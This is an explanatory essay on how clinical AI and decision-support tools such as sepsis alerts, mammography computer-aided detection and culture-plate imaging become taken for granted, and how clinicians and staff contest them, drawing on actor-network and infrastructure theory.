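# Contesting Clinical AI Systems That Have Become Taken for Granted

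## What does it mean to contest a clinical AI system that is taken for granted?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification, alert or recommendation about a patient. Some of it is decades old and simply applies a few rules or adds up points. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, which derives its rules from past patients' records. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated into their electronic health records in 2024. Contesting such a system means challenging one of its outputs, or its use, before someone who can change it. This becomes harder once staff no longer think of the system as open to challenge.

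Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, ran into this difficulty in an emergency department a few years ago. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart was still listening to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required for a flagged patient. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the routine volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction and cited the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who had overheard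 the argument changed the order.

The flag determined who would see the woman next and what that person would do, because the hospital had embedded it. People embed a system by building it into routine work, records, protocols or payment, so that care proceeds through it by default. Howe (2026), in *Taking Care (for Granted)*, a doctoral thesis on new technologies in healthcare, uses "embedding" for the whole process from a technology's first acceptance to its becoming part of standard care. By then staff often take it for granted, using it without asking whether they should or whether it is right. The charge nurse's reply seems to be an example, but the account is Hart's, and the hospital would not discuss the case beyond saying that AI supports its care teams' judgment and does not supersede it.

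### Two meanings of "black box"

Critics of clinical AI often call it a black box. The phrase has a technical meaning and a sociological one, and a system can be a black box in either sense alone.

The technical meaning is opacity, where people cannot see how the inputs produce the output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two forms, following Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means experts who inspect a neural network cannot tell how its training data led to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference opacity means they cannot tell why the trained network turns a given input into a given output. In both cases, anyone can still check what went in and what came out.

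Sociologists of science call a system blackboxed when it works well enough, or is settled enough, that people attend only to what goes in and what comes out. Latour (1987) gives an example in *Science in Action*, an early work of actor-network theory, which explains stability by tracing the ties among people, devices, texts and organisations. The book opens in Paris in 1985 with a programmer who is displaying the DNA double helix on an office computer and has no doubts about the helix or the machine. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick could not yet tell whether DNA had two strands or three, or whether it was a helix at all. In 1980, the engineers building that model of computer could barely keep a prototype running for a few seconds. By 1985 both problems had been solved, and the programmer needed to attend only to inputs and outputs. Blackboxing does not depend on secrecy, since the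 programmer could look up the structure of DNA in a textbook.

Body mass index, which is not AI, is a medical example of blackboxing without opacity. The formula is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a patient can check it on a phone. Clinics routinely compare the result with fixed cut-offs, but hardly anyone asks why the formula squares the height or whether the cut-offs suit the patient. By contrast, a chatbot that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot project is opaque but far from taken for granted. Nobody can fully trace how such a model reaches an answer, and physicians' associations have openly opposed the removal of human oversight.

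Much of the difference comes from newness. Howe argues that new technologies have to overcome doubts about their legitimacy that people no longer raise about established ones. Winter and Carusi (2022) make a related point in *(De)troubling transparency*, arguing that much medical knowledge is already opaque, but in familiar ways. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews a debate in which opponents of mandatory explanation often point out that clinicians act on magnetic resonance imaging scans every day without being able to explain how the scanner works.

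So people can see how a model works without reconsidering its use. Suppose the sepsis system had shown Hart and the charge nurse which readings set it off. Low blood pressure would presumably have been among them, and the woman's blood pressure really was low. The explanation would have been accurate, but the instruction to give fluids would have stood because it came from the protocol, not the model's calculations.

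Greater openness can even help a system become taken for granted. Winter and Carusi studied the development of an algorithm that screens for pulmonary hypertension, a rare lung disease, at a British referral centre. Clinical experts worked with the developers to check the data, build the software and train the model. They came to recognise their own reasoning in it, which made it less alien and easier to accept. The account of this algorithm rests on interviews with three people, so it is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does. Explanations added to a finished product have less predictable effects. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review from November 2026, reports that they may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

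Opacity still matters. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, argues that when a hospital applies a black box to a population unlike the one in its training data, the system's failures go unnoticed until patients are harmed. *Rethinking explainability* (2022) holds instead that a lack of explanation brings nothing new to the encounter between physician and patient. That seems too hasty. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, grant that doctors have always relied on colleagues whose reasoning they cannot inspect, but a radiologist who cannot say why a nodule looks malignant can still answer questions, argue back and bear responsibility, while a deployed model can do none of these things. Contestability, the degree to which people who challenge a system have a real chance of changing something, therefore depends on more than explainability.

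### What there is to challenge

The narrowest way to contest a clinical AI system is to override a single output. A clinician who thinks the flag or the recommended action is wrong may decide to act against it in that one case. Hart's refusal to start the fluids was an override, and the physician's new order put it into effect.

A clinician may also object to using the system for a particular patient at all. This probably describes Hart's complaint better. He objected to letting a routine triggered by the flag, and designed for patients whose kidneys could cope with the fluid, govern the care of a woman on dialysis. Nothing in the account suggests that he disputed the possibility of sepsis. Someone with authority over the patient's care has to hear such an objection, so Hart had to contest the use of the system as well as decline to follow it. The charge nurse rejected his objection, and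 the physician accepted it. Patients are in a similar position even when they contest a single output, since they cannot change orders themselves and can only take their challenge to someone who can.

Reopening a system means going beyond the individual patient to reconsider its place in care. This could mean asking whether the hospital should run it, for which patients, with what settings, or what should follow automatically from a flag. In Henderson, it would have meant asking whether a sepsis flag should lead to an instruction for fluids before anyone has checked for kidney failure. Nurses' unions have pressed for influence over such decisions. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reported that National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, had helped to organise more than 20 demonstrations, partly to demand a say in how hospitals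 use AI.

Contesting a system successfully at one level can leave the others unchanged. Hart's patient got a different treatment, but Scientific American mentions no change to the flag or the protocol, and without one the same instruction would apply to the next dialysis patient. Hanhart and Zohar explain that this is the normal outcome for the diagnostic systems they discuss, because the models are fixed when regulators clear them and do not learn from clinicians who overrule them. An override therefore corrects one decision but does not change the system or the institution unless someone has built a channel to receive it. The problem is worse because a model tends to fail on the same kinds of patient in every hospital that runs it, whereas one radiologist's mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other. Overrides correct the model's errors one at a time, and only when a clinician notices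 them.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Bedside staff can conclude that an alert is false, but hospital policy requires them to evaluate it first, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that its care teams still make the decisions. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Mitchell's complaint, which is about having to respond to every alert.

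In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, had used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion beforehand. Nurses wanted to know how well the device worked on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts. They heard that it could help detect hemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain) early. Beebe objected that the three vital signs change late in such a stroke, and that the device did not measure early signs such as slurred speech or trouble waking. The hospital dropped the BioButton after about a year.

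Nurses had objected to the BioButton, but the reason UC Davis gave for its decision was that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. The device was also still a pilot, running alongside those monitors, and little else depended on it. UC Davis was therefore still deciding whether to use it, not reopening a settled question. Decisions at this level also come too late for current patients, since a setting that a committee changes next month does not help the person the system flags today.

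### How often an alert is right

Disputes at all of these levels tend to become disputes about error rates, and opposing sides often quote different rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it is the figure closest to a nurse's experience of alerts. If Mitchell's estimate is right, the positive predictive value of the alerts in Modesto is about 50%.

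One example is SkinVision, a smartphone app that uses a neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions into high and low risk. Its maker advertises a sensitivity of 95%, but more recent research that Howe cites found a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 70%. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 lesions are cancerous.

| | Cancerous | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 87 | 270 | 357 |
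| Not flagged | 13 | 630 | 643 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The app catches 87 of the 100 cancers, but only 87 of its 357 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 24%. If only 10 of the 1,000 lesions were cancerous, the app would raise about 306 flags, of which about 9 (3%) would be correct. The app is the same in both cases and only the mix of patients differs. A manufacturer who reports that a system finds most cases and a nurse who complains that most of its alerts are wrong can therefore both be right.

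Many systems compute a score and raise an alert only when the score reaches a set level, called the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Someone has to judge how many false alarms are worth one earlier diagnosis, because no statistic can identify the correct setting. In an embedded system, the staff who answer the alerts may never learn who made that judgment or when.

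None of these measures can establish whether the system has classified a particular patient correctly. Hanhart and Zohar argue that this is true even of automated screening for diabetic eye disease, where pooled results from real-world use reach about 0.96 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of sick from healthy and 0.5 means chance. Hart's discovery of the catheter would have mattered just as much if the sepsis system had had an excellent record.

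### Why staff cannot question everything

Nurses who re-examined every thermometer, pump and laboratory result on every shift would have no time left for patients. Howe notes that people have to take the familiar parts of their surroundings for granted to function, because this keeps their attention free for what is new or threatening. Latour similarly accepts that the programmer in Paris has two black boxes that "cannot and should not be reopened" during a day's work. The programmer's real risks lay in the research that the boxes made possible.

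Some clinical systems deserve to be taken for granted. CONCERN, an early warning system, uses patterns in nurses' documentation to identify hospital patients who are about to get worse. University of Colorado Anschutz, which helped to develop it, reports that in a large randomised study the system predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier and was associated with better survival and shorter stays. If a team debated the model's validity at every warning, it would use up the time gained.

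Hanhart and Zohar adopt a definition on which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely the things that make it reliable. Checking less saves time, but it also means that a later fault can go unnoticed.

Tools can become routine quickly. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 355 US clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions, in January 2024, and 703,265 used it in June 2026. These clinicians choose to consult it, whereas an embedded alert arrives unasked, and heavy use doesn't prove that people have stopped questioning a tool. But such rapid adoption leaves little time to reconsider, which worsens a problem that Howe takes from the technology scholar David Collingridge: nobody can adequately predict a technology's effects before it is embedded, and once it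 is entrenched it is much harder to change.

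## How does a diagnostic system become a settled part of a clinical network?

In 2001, US radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. By 2008, they used it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CAD software marks areas of a breast X-ray that may be abnormal, and a radiologist then decides whether they are. It predates the deep-learning systems that hospitals buy today but has much the same role. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved CAD in 1998, so approval alone did not make it routine. Proof that it worked did not make it routine either, because the evidence was still sparse (Lehman et al., 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

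Actor-network theorists would explain the change by asking who and what came to depend on CAD, and how.

### How a black box closes and opens

In *Science in Action*, Latour describes two ways people respond to a statement. They may act on it, which draws their attention away from how it was produced, or they may question where it came from. If diagnostic software marks a mass in the left breast, for example, a clinician might book a biopsy or ask whether the image was blurred. Latour calls the phrases that encourage either response modalities, and says they set how much weight a listener gives the statement. Once a system is a black box, people mostly act on its outputs and seldom ask how it produced them.

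In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) distinguishes intermediaries, whose output follows entirely from their input, from mediators, which change what passes through them. An observer can safely ignore what happens inside an intermediary. People who take a machine for granted treat it as an intermediary, but it may be a mediator.

One chapter of the book, *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, describes an overhead projector that hardly anyone notices until it breaks down during a lecture. Repairers gather round, and the audience discovers a lens, a bulb and a group of people with particular skills. Each part is a smaller black box that could also fail. Latour lays out seven steps, from components that have nothing to do with one another to an assembly that counts as one thing, or as nothing at all. He calls the process reversible blackboxing because an assembly can move along these steps in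 both directions.

The same chapter explains why people cooperate with a device whose purpose they don't share. In its example, a university that wants drivers to slow down for students' safety builds a speed bump, and drivers slow down to protect their suspension. Latour calls the change in the drivers' goal "translation" and the transfer of the rule from a sign or a police officer to a concrete bump "delegation."

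### Callon's four moments of translation

Callon came to the idea of translation while studying a French programme to develop an electric car in the 1970s. In the interview *From Innovation to Markets and Back* (Mallard and Callon, 2023), he explains that he wanted to know why certain innovations find their public. Existing work in sociology and economics dealt with laboratories, firms or consumers, and he needed a concept that could connect them.

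Callon's best-known case study, *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), follows three marine researchers who had seen Japanese growers raise scallops on underwater collectors. The scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, was shrinking, and the researchers proposed to try the Japanese method there. Callon divides their efforts into four "moments", which can overlap.

In the first, problematisation, the researchers defined the other parties and what each wanted. The fishermen wanted a long-term income, scientific colleagues wanted knowledge about a neglected species, and the scallops needed protection from predators. The researchers argued that all these goals depended on the same question, whether the larvae of the local species attach themselves to a support. This made their own research programme an obligatory passage point, which everyone else had to go through to get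 what they wanted.

Interessement is the work of holding the parties in these roles by weakening their ties to anything else. The researchers put out fine-meshed bags for the larvae on lines in the sea, which kept out starfish and the fishermen's dredges. They also met with the fishermen's representatives and showed them graphs of the declining stock. When interessement succeeds, the parties accept their roles, which is called enrolment. The researchers had to try different depths and materials before enough larvae attached. Their colleagues accepted the result provided the researchers credited earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

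The last moment is mobilisation, in which a few representatives come to speak for everyone. A small number of larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen. The researchers counted the larvae and plotted the counts as curves, and in a conference room in Brest in November 1974, they could speak for all parties.

The arrangement did not last. In later years the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, despite their delegates' promises, fishermen dredged the protected area where the first young scallops were growing. Callon calls this dissidence. In his essay on the electric car, quoted in Spinuzzi (2005), he insists that "no translation can be taken for granted" because there is always resistance.

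Callon describes larvae and fishermen in the same terms, a rule he calls generalised symmetry. Readers can accept this rule without believing that scallops have intentions. Either the larvae or the fishermen could make the project fail, and Callon wanted to describe them without assuming in advance which of them mattered.

### The allies of computer-aided detection

CAD went through similar moments in a different order. Its promoters defined the problem as cancers that radiologists overlook, and offered the software as the remedy. Mobilisation came early. The first favourable studies took place in laboratories and measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Those mammograms stood for all the women whom clinics would later screen, much as a few larvae stood for the bay.

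| Ally | What it contributed | What tied it in |
|---|---|---|
| R2 Technology, the manufacturer | The software and the data for approval | Sales, which needed approval and then payment |
| FDA | Permission to sell, in 1998 | The company's data on safety and effectiveness |
| Congress and Medicare | Coverage by law, and higher payment from 2002 | A legal duty to pay |
| Private insurers | In many cases, over $20 per examination | A separate charge that they accepted |
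| Screening facilities | Equipment, workstations and staff | Extra income from each examination |
| Radiologists | A decision on every mark | The hope of missing fewer cancers, and marks already on the screen |
| Digital mammography | Images in a form that software can process | Facilities' move from film to digital equipment |
| Women who attended screening | The mammograms | CAD came with the examination |

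The dates and fees are on record, but some of the motives in the last column are inferences. The payment looks like the most important of these ties. Three years after approval, CAD was used in fewer than one screening mammogram in 20, and its rapid growth came after Medicare raised its payment rate. The fee worked rather like the speed bump. A facility could switch CAD on to earn a few dollars per examination, whatever its radiologists thought of the marks, and Medicare would see the use of a cancer-detection technology go up. But while a speed bump does slow cars down, greater use of CAD did not in itself mean better cancer detection.

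Payment was probably not the only cause. Facilities were replacing film with digital equipment in the same years, which made the software easier to add. Among 5.2 million screening mammograms from US community practices, the share that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Nobody compared clinics that went digital with the extra fee to clinics that went digital without it.

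Clinics were making CAD routine while researchers were still disputing its value, and the published doubts seem to have done little to stop them. In 2005 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, wanted more information before anyone drew conclusions about CAD's effect on mammography. A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies found that CAD led radiologists to recall more women for further tests, with no significant gain in cancers detected. A controversy in the journals does not necessarily lead clinics to reconsider a system, because other ties hold it in place there.

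### What the mammograms showed

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital screening mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. The mammograms were taken between 2003 and 2009 and involved 323,973 women, 271 radiologists and 66 facilities. Using cancer registries, the researchers identified 3,159 breast cancers diagnosed within a year of screening. They counted a negative reading as a miss if the woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within that year.

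Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and specificity was almost identical at 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive early form of breast cancer, with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 examinations) than without it (0.9). Nobody has established that finding more of these cases improves women's outcomes.

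Most worryingly, the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without had a sensitivity of 83.3% with the tool and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of detecting a cancer with CAD were about half the odds without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

That result is uncertain. The interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference, and Lehman and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on a subgroup. CAD was also not assigned at random, so radiologists may have reserved it for harder mammograms. The evidence that CAD brought no benefit is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

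If the harm was real, Latour's distinction between intermediaries and mediators may help explain it. Insurers and facilities treated CAD as an intermediary that added marks to a radiologist's reading and so could only increase the number of cancers found. In a statement the Group Health Research Institute issued with the study, Constance Lehman suggested that radiologists may depend too much on the software and ignore suspicious areas it has left unmarked. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them. If Lehman is right, the software was a mediator, because it changed how radiologists looked at the rest of the image.

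Dismissing false marks also took work. A typical screening examination had about three. Lehman and colleagues took the most optimistic published estimate, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%, and calculated that radiologists would find roughly one extra cancer per 1,000 women but would have to discount between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

They put the annual cost at over $400 million. Their figures imply about 26 million screening examinations with CAD each year, for which Medicare paid roughly $7 each and many private insurers paid over $20. Diana Miglioretti, the senior author, called the total a gross underestimate because it used Medicare's rate. But 26 million examinations at $7 come to about $180 million, so the estimate already seems to allow for higher private payments.

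### What happened to the payment, and how reversible CAD was

An editorial published with the study concluded that Medicare should stop covering CAD. Instead, from 2017, Medicare stopped paying for CAD separately and included it in the payment for the mammogram. The new billing descriptions covered the examination including CAD "when performed". It is unclear whether the study caused this change. US billing rules tend to merge services that clinicians nearly always bill together, so CAD's popularity may have been enough to cause it.

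After the change, facilities no longer earned extra income by using the software, and insurers saved nothing when a facility stopped using it. Bills also stopped listing the software separately, so researchers could no longer use them to count how often radiologists used it. Manufacturers kept selling CAD and have since released deep-learning products that replace the older software in mammography.

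In a chapter for Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), Callon proposed two tests of how irreversible a choice like this has become. The first is whether people can still return to the point where it was only one option among several. The second is how far it shapes later choices.

The adoption of CAD was never very hard to reverse. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 never used it and 107 moved between reading with and without it, so radiologists could clearly still read unaided. A radiologist could go back by switching off a program. Until 2017, a facility that went back gave up income on every examination, which was a real cost but not a prohibitive one.

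CAD's influence on later choices was greater. Clinics got used to reading mammograms beside computer marks, and manufacturers gained a place in the workflow for new products. A facility considering a deep-learning product today may well ask which software should mark its mammograms, and no longer whether any should. The earlier decision to use CAD has narrowed the question in this way even if the newer product turns out to be much better.

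### A rule that was still open

A microbiology laboratory in Europe shows what people can challenge before a system reaches this stage. *What is Worth Seeing?* (Yrivarren and Domènech, 2026) reports seven months of fieldwork at a company that automates clinical laboratories. The company had sold the laboratory an imaging system that photographs culture plates, the dishes on which technicians grow bacteria from patients' samples. Algorithms detect and count the colonies, and if–then rules sort the plates into folders. The sale would not be complete until the laboratory accepted the system's performance.

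During testing, the developers compared the system's results with technicians' routine results. The algorithms had picked out microcolonies, specks about 0.1 millimetres across, on plates that technicians had recorded as negative or as having only the main growth. The developers did not think this was a serious mistake by the technicians. In their experience, busy laboratories ignored such specks, which one manager called "unfortunate beasts". But the system's rules still had to cover them, so the developers offered three options: set a threshold below which the system would call the plate negative, create a separate folder for insignificant growth, or leave the results as they were.

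They wanted the meetings to settle only this point. They repeated in their slides that the software could detect microcolonies, and did not treat that as open to discussion. The laboratory's staff did not keep to the agenda. The manager refused to approve a rule based on pictures in a presentation, because the problem might be how long the plates had incubated. "We want to have the plates in our hands," she said. The laboratory's engineer asked what a microcolony was. A young developer answered that it was a small colony, which made the laboratory's staff laugh, and then explained that it was whatever the software identified as one by size and colour. The engineer also objected that the algorithms treated the two halves of a divided plate differently, whereas the laboratory judged both by the same criteria.

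The laboratory's staff took images that the developers had presented as finished results and traced them back to the conditions that produced them, including the plate, the incubation time, the definitions and the design of the algorithms. Yrivarren and Domènech call this "image reversibility", a term that builds on Latour's modalities. The staff moved the judgement from slides back to physical plates, raised matters the developers had not planned to discuss, and disputed how the algorithms should interpret what they detected.

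The laboratory could still negotiate the threshold, the folders, the definition of a microcolony and even the type of plate. When the developers found that no existing algorithm could handle white colonies on an opaque white surface, they built a new neural network. Radiologists using CAD had no comparable influence. They could dismiss a mark, but they could not ask the manufacturer to redefine what the software counted as suspicious, and the manufacturer did not need their agreement to make a sale.

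The final rule kept almost the same threshold as the first version but reversed the effect of a dominant organism. At first, the system was to disregard microcolonies if there were fewer than ten and another organism dominated the plate. In the final version, it could discard nine or fewer, but if an organism such as *Enterococcus* or *Streptococcus* dominated the plate, it had to take the microcolonies into account and send the plate for review.

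Good arguments alone probably don't explain the agreement, which came a year later, when the laboratory accepted the developers' original suggestion to replace its opaque plates with clear ones. The researchers heard that the laboratory had replaced the leadership team responsible for the project, and they think this probably explains the change. The study covers one company and one client, mostly from the developers' side. It shows that a laboratory can challenge a great deal before deployment, but not how often laboratories do.

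The rule will probably be much harder to see once the system is in use. A manager at the company said the system appeals to large laboratories mainly because it puts all the negative plates in one folder, where staff can discard them with a single click. A technician who discards plates this way a year later will have no particular reason to know that people once argued about what "negative" should mean.

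### Does the theory explain anything?

*Actor-Network Theory* (Lezaun, 2017) reviews several criticisms of the theory. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, sociologists of science, objected to its treatment of things as actors. They argued that a sociologist who writes that scallops did or did not attach has to rely on marine biologists, usually the ones who won the argument, and so repeats the winners' science in a new vocabulary. The historian Simon Schaffer made a related criticism of Latour's study of Louis Pasteur. Latour meant to show how many allies Pasteur had needed, but Schaffer thought he had turned Pasteur back into a miracle-worker by paying so little attention to the ambiguity of experiments.

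Callon and Latour replied that they had never wanted to give a social explanation of anything. Sociologists usually explain a technology by pointing to interests, classes or professions, as if these were already fixed. Callon and Latour want to explain how interests, classes and professions take shape and hold together, and technologies are part of that explanation.

The history of CAD gives this reply some support. Anyone who appeals to radiologists' professional interests has to explain why those interests favoured CAD in 2008 and not in 2001. The profession was much the same in both years, but payments and equipment had changed, which changed what it made sense for a facility to do.

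The critics are still right that a list of allies does not show which of them mattered most. The argument that the payment mattered rests on comparing use before and after 2002, which is ordinary causal reasoning that doesn't require Callon's vocabulary. The theory helps researchers decide what to examine, such as the move to digital equipment or the mammograms that represented real patients.

Collins and Yearley's objection also applies to CAD. An observer who followed the network in 2002 would have had little evidence beyond what the manufacturers and the laboratory studies provided, and might well have described an accurate tool gathering support. To say that the tool brought no benefit, an analyst has to accept the later findings from the cancer registries. Callon asks the analyst to stay impartial between the parties to a scientific dispute, which is sensible when studying how a system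 became established. Clinicians who want to contest a system cannot follow this rule, because they have to argue that the system is wrong.

### Power, and people outside the network

Another common criticism is that the theory focuses on the people who build networks and neglects those whom the networks burden. Susan Leigh Star argued this in the same 1991 collection as Callon's chapter on irreversibility, using her allergy to onions as an example. At McDonald's, a hamburger without onions took so long that she found it quicker to order the standard one and scrape them off. The chain's arrangements were stable and efficient for customers who fitted them, but they left Star with extra work. She argued that a standardised network is always stable for some people and not for others, and that studies written from the position of its managers tend to miss this.

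Callon presented his scallop study as an approach to power from the start, and he treats power as a result. Three researchers at Brest became influential because they had managed to speak for fishermen, colleagues and scallops, and he points out that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak". Latour and Callon (1981), in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, argue more generally that analysts should follow how some actors grow, rather than begin with large and small ones. On this view, Medicare's power over mammography comes from the number of clinics whose income passes through it. Latour (1999) answers the charge that the theory neglects social structure by saying that it was never meant to take a position in the debate between structure and individual agency.

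These replies deal better with people who have a place in the network than with people who never got one. Callon can describe how the delegates came to speak for the fishermen because the fishermen later rebelled openly. Women who had mammograms with CAD did not rebel in this way. Most of them probably did not know the software was used, and a woman whose cancer a radiologist missed could hardly have known whether CAD had played a part. An analyst who followed only open conflict would have missed their experience, which became visible only when researchers linked hundreds of thousands of records to cancer registries.

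Research on health systems suggests that actor-network theory can account for more than its critics allow. Cresswell, Worth and Sheikh (2010), in *Actor-Network Theory and its role in understanding the implementation of information technology*, describe a study of cervical screening in which general practitioners both recruited women into the programme and criticised it. People can therefore challenge a network without leaving it. In their own research on electronic records in England, Cresswell and colleagues found that nurses at one site had been ordering X-rays on paper forms, which doctors had often signed in advance. The new software ended this informal arrangement because it did not give nurses the access rights to order X-rays, so consultants had to order them themselves. Cresswell and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the theory pragmatically, partly because critics have found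 too little in it about people's intentions, values and past experience.

Star's question about who does not fit applies readily to the microbiology laboratory. The dispute began with plates that technicians had read, and its outcome would decide which plates they had to look at again. The developers took the rules from the head of the laboratory or a senior microbiologist because technicians rotated and did not always agree with one another. The laboratory manager and the engineer spoke for the technicians at the meetings. Patients were even further removed from these discussions. A developer who worked on the lighting said he saw the plates as just images, made of numbers and pixels, and saw nothing wrong with that.

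## Why do clinicians stop noticing an embedded system?

In a Dutch general practice, a GP examined a spot on a patient's skin and thought it was probably a harmless wart. The patient had already photographed it with SkinVision, a skin cancer app, which rated it high risk while a scab covered it and low risk after the scab fell off. The GP told the patient not to worry, but because of the earlier high rating, she booked an appointment to remove the spot and send it for analysis. In a questionnaire afterwards, she answered "No" when asked whether the app's result would change her plan.

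Howe reports this consultation from fieldwork on the app between 2020 and 2023. The GP may have made a mistake on the form or worried about liability, but Howe thinks it more likely that she did not notice the app's influence, or did not think of it as influence. This was a single consultation, and analysing a doubtful spot may have been good medicine. Still, the GP seems not to have known that she had followed the app, which goes beyond automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output against other evidence.

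Payments and equipment can keep a system in use, as they did with CAD, but they don't explain why people who work with it every day stop thinking about it. Sociologists have offered several explanations, which differ on when someone might start thinking about it again.

### Infrastructure that works

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied software for geneticists who worked on the same species of worm in laboratories far apart. The geneticists liked the software, but many had trouble signing on and using it. In Star and Ruhleder's view, a thing becomes infrastructure for certain people when it supports their work without needing their attention, not because it is a particular kind of object. Several properties help explain how this happens.

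One reason is embeddedness, which means that infrastructure sits inside other arrangements. If a risk score appears in a column of the patient list, a nurse who opens the list sees the score without deciding to consult it.

People also learn infrastructure as they become members of a group. A new nurse has to ask what the score means and what to do when it reaches 7. A few months later, the nurse reacts to a 7 as everyone else does and might struggle to explain why a 6 is different. This familiarity is part of belonging, so someone who keeps asking about the score presumably risks looking like a beginner.

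Infrastructure also grows on the systems and habits already in place, called the installed base, and inherits their strengths and limits. Optical fibres, for example, run along old railway lines. *Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) follows a medical example at a Danish hospital from 2019 to 2024. Apollo is AI software that looks for urgent findings in brain scans while the patient is still in the scanner. Before routine use, clinicians and developers had to connect it to the hospital's image archive and records, put its output on screens that staff already watched, and work out who should notice a suggestion and respond to it. They agreed that Apollo could help set priorities but should not become an authority on the diagnosis.

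Nielsen managed projects for the company behind Apollo, which gave her access to the negotiations but also a stake in them. Her account suggests that the hospital wanted Apollo to fit its existing division of responsibility rather than to reorganise around the software. Users of a system introduced this way have to change very little, so they have little reason to keep thinking about it.

Finally, infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks. When a server goes down or a bridge washes out, everyone who relied on it has to find another way to do their work.

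### An obstacle for someone else

The same arrangement can be infrastructure for one person and a barrier for another. Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, gives a non-AI example, the International Classification of Diseases, which is a long list of codes for illnesses and causes of death. It is built into medical and insurance software and used on death certificates. When Star wrote, the list had codes for falling from a car or a commode but not from an elephant. It covered addiction to heroin and absinthe but not petrol sniffing, a serious problem among young Aboriginal people in Australian cities. A clerk who only recorded cases that the list covered would have no reason to notice what it left out.

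Howe describes a similar problem with digital check-in kiosks, which are also not AI, at a Dutch hospital that wanted to reduce its front-desk staff. For many patients, a kiosk was simply how they checked in, and some felt more in control of their care. But patients with poor sight or little experience of technology could not use the kiosks. The receptionists had also been spotting patients who were doing badly and getting them help, but this became apparent only after the receptionists were gone. Other staff, including doctors, then had to deal with patients who had ended up in the wrong place.

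Designers build a system around what they expect its users to do, so users who behave as expected rarely encounter its limits. Someone who wants to know what an embedded system does may therefore learn more from the people it fits badly than from its regular users.

### The work of making something normal

Star and Ruhleder describe what infrastructure is like once people have stopped noticing it. Carl May and colleagues are more interested in the work that people do to get to that point. Their Normalization Process Theory, which began as a model in the 2000s, divides this work into four kinds:

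- **Coherence** is making sense of a new practice and how it differs from the old one.
- **Cognitive participation** is committing to the practice and getting others to commit.
- **Collective action** is carrying it out, which includes fitting it into consultations, trusting the knowledge behind it, dividing up the tasks and finding the resources.
- **Reflexive monitoring** is judging how the practice is going, and changing it if necessary.

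This suggests that attention fades once people have settled what a system is for and who should do what. Working this out takes hard thought, but afterwards people can mostly just carry out the tasks, and new colleagues can learn them without hearing the earlier discussion.

*Arduous implementation* (Elwyn, Légaré and colleagues, 2008) used an early version of the theory to explain why clinicians had not taken up patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites that set out a patient's options and the likely results of each. The aids had improved patients' knowledge and confidence in trials, and researchers often blamed lack of time for the aids' failure to spread. Elwyn and colleagues thought that a list of barriers was not enough. Consultations already had a normal form in which the expert led, and training, colleagues' habits and earlier visits all reinforced it. A decision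 aid gave the doctor and the patient new tasks that did not fit this form. So clinicians had stopped noticing the old way of deciding, and they noticed the decision aid because it interrupted that routine.

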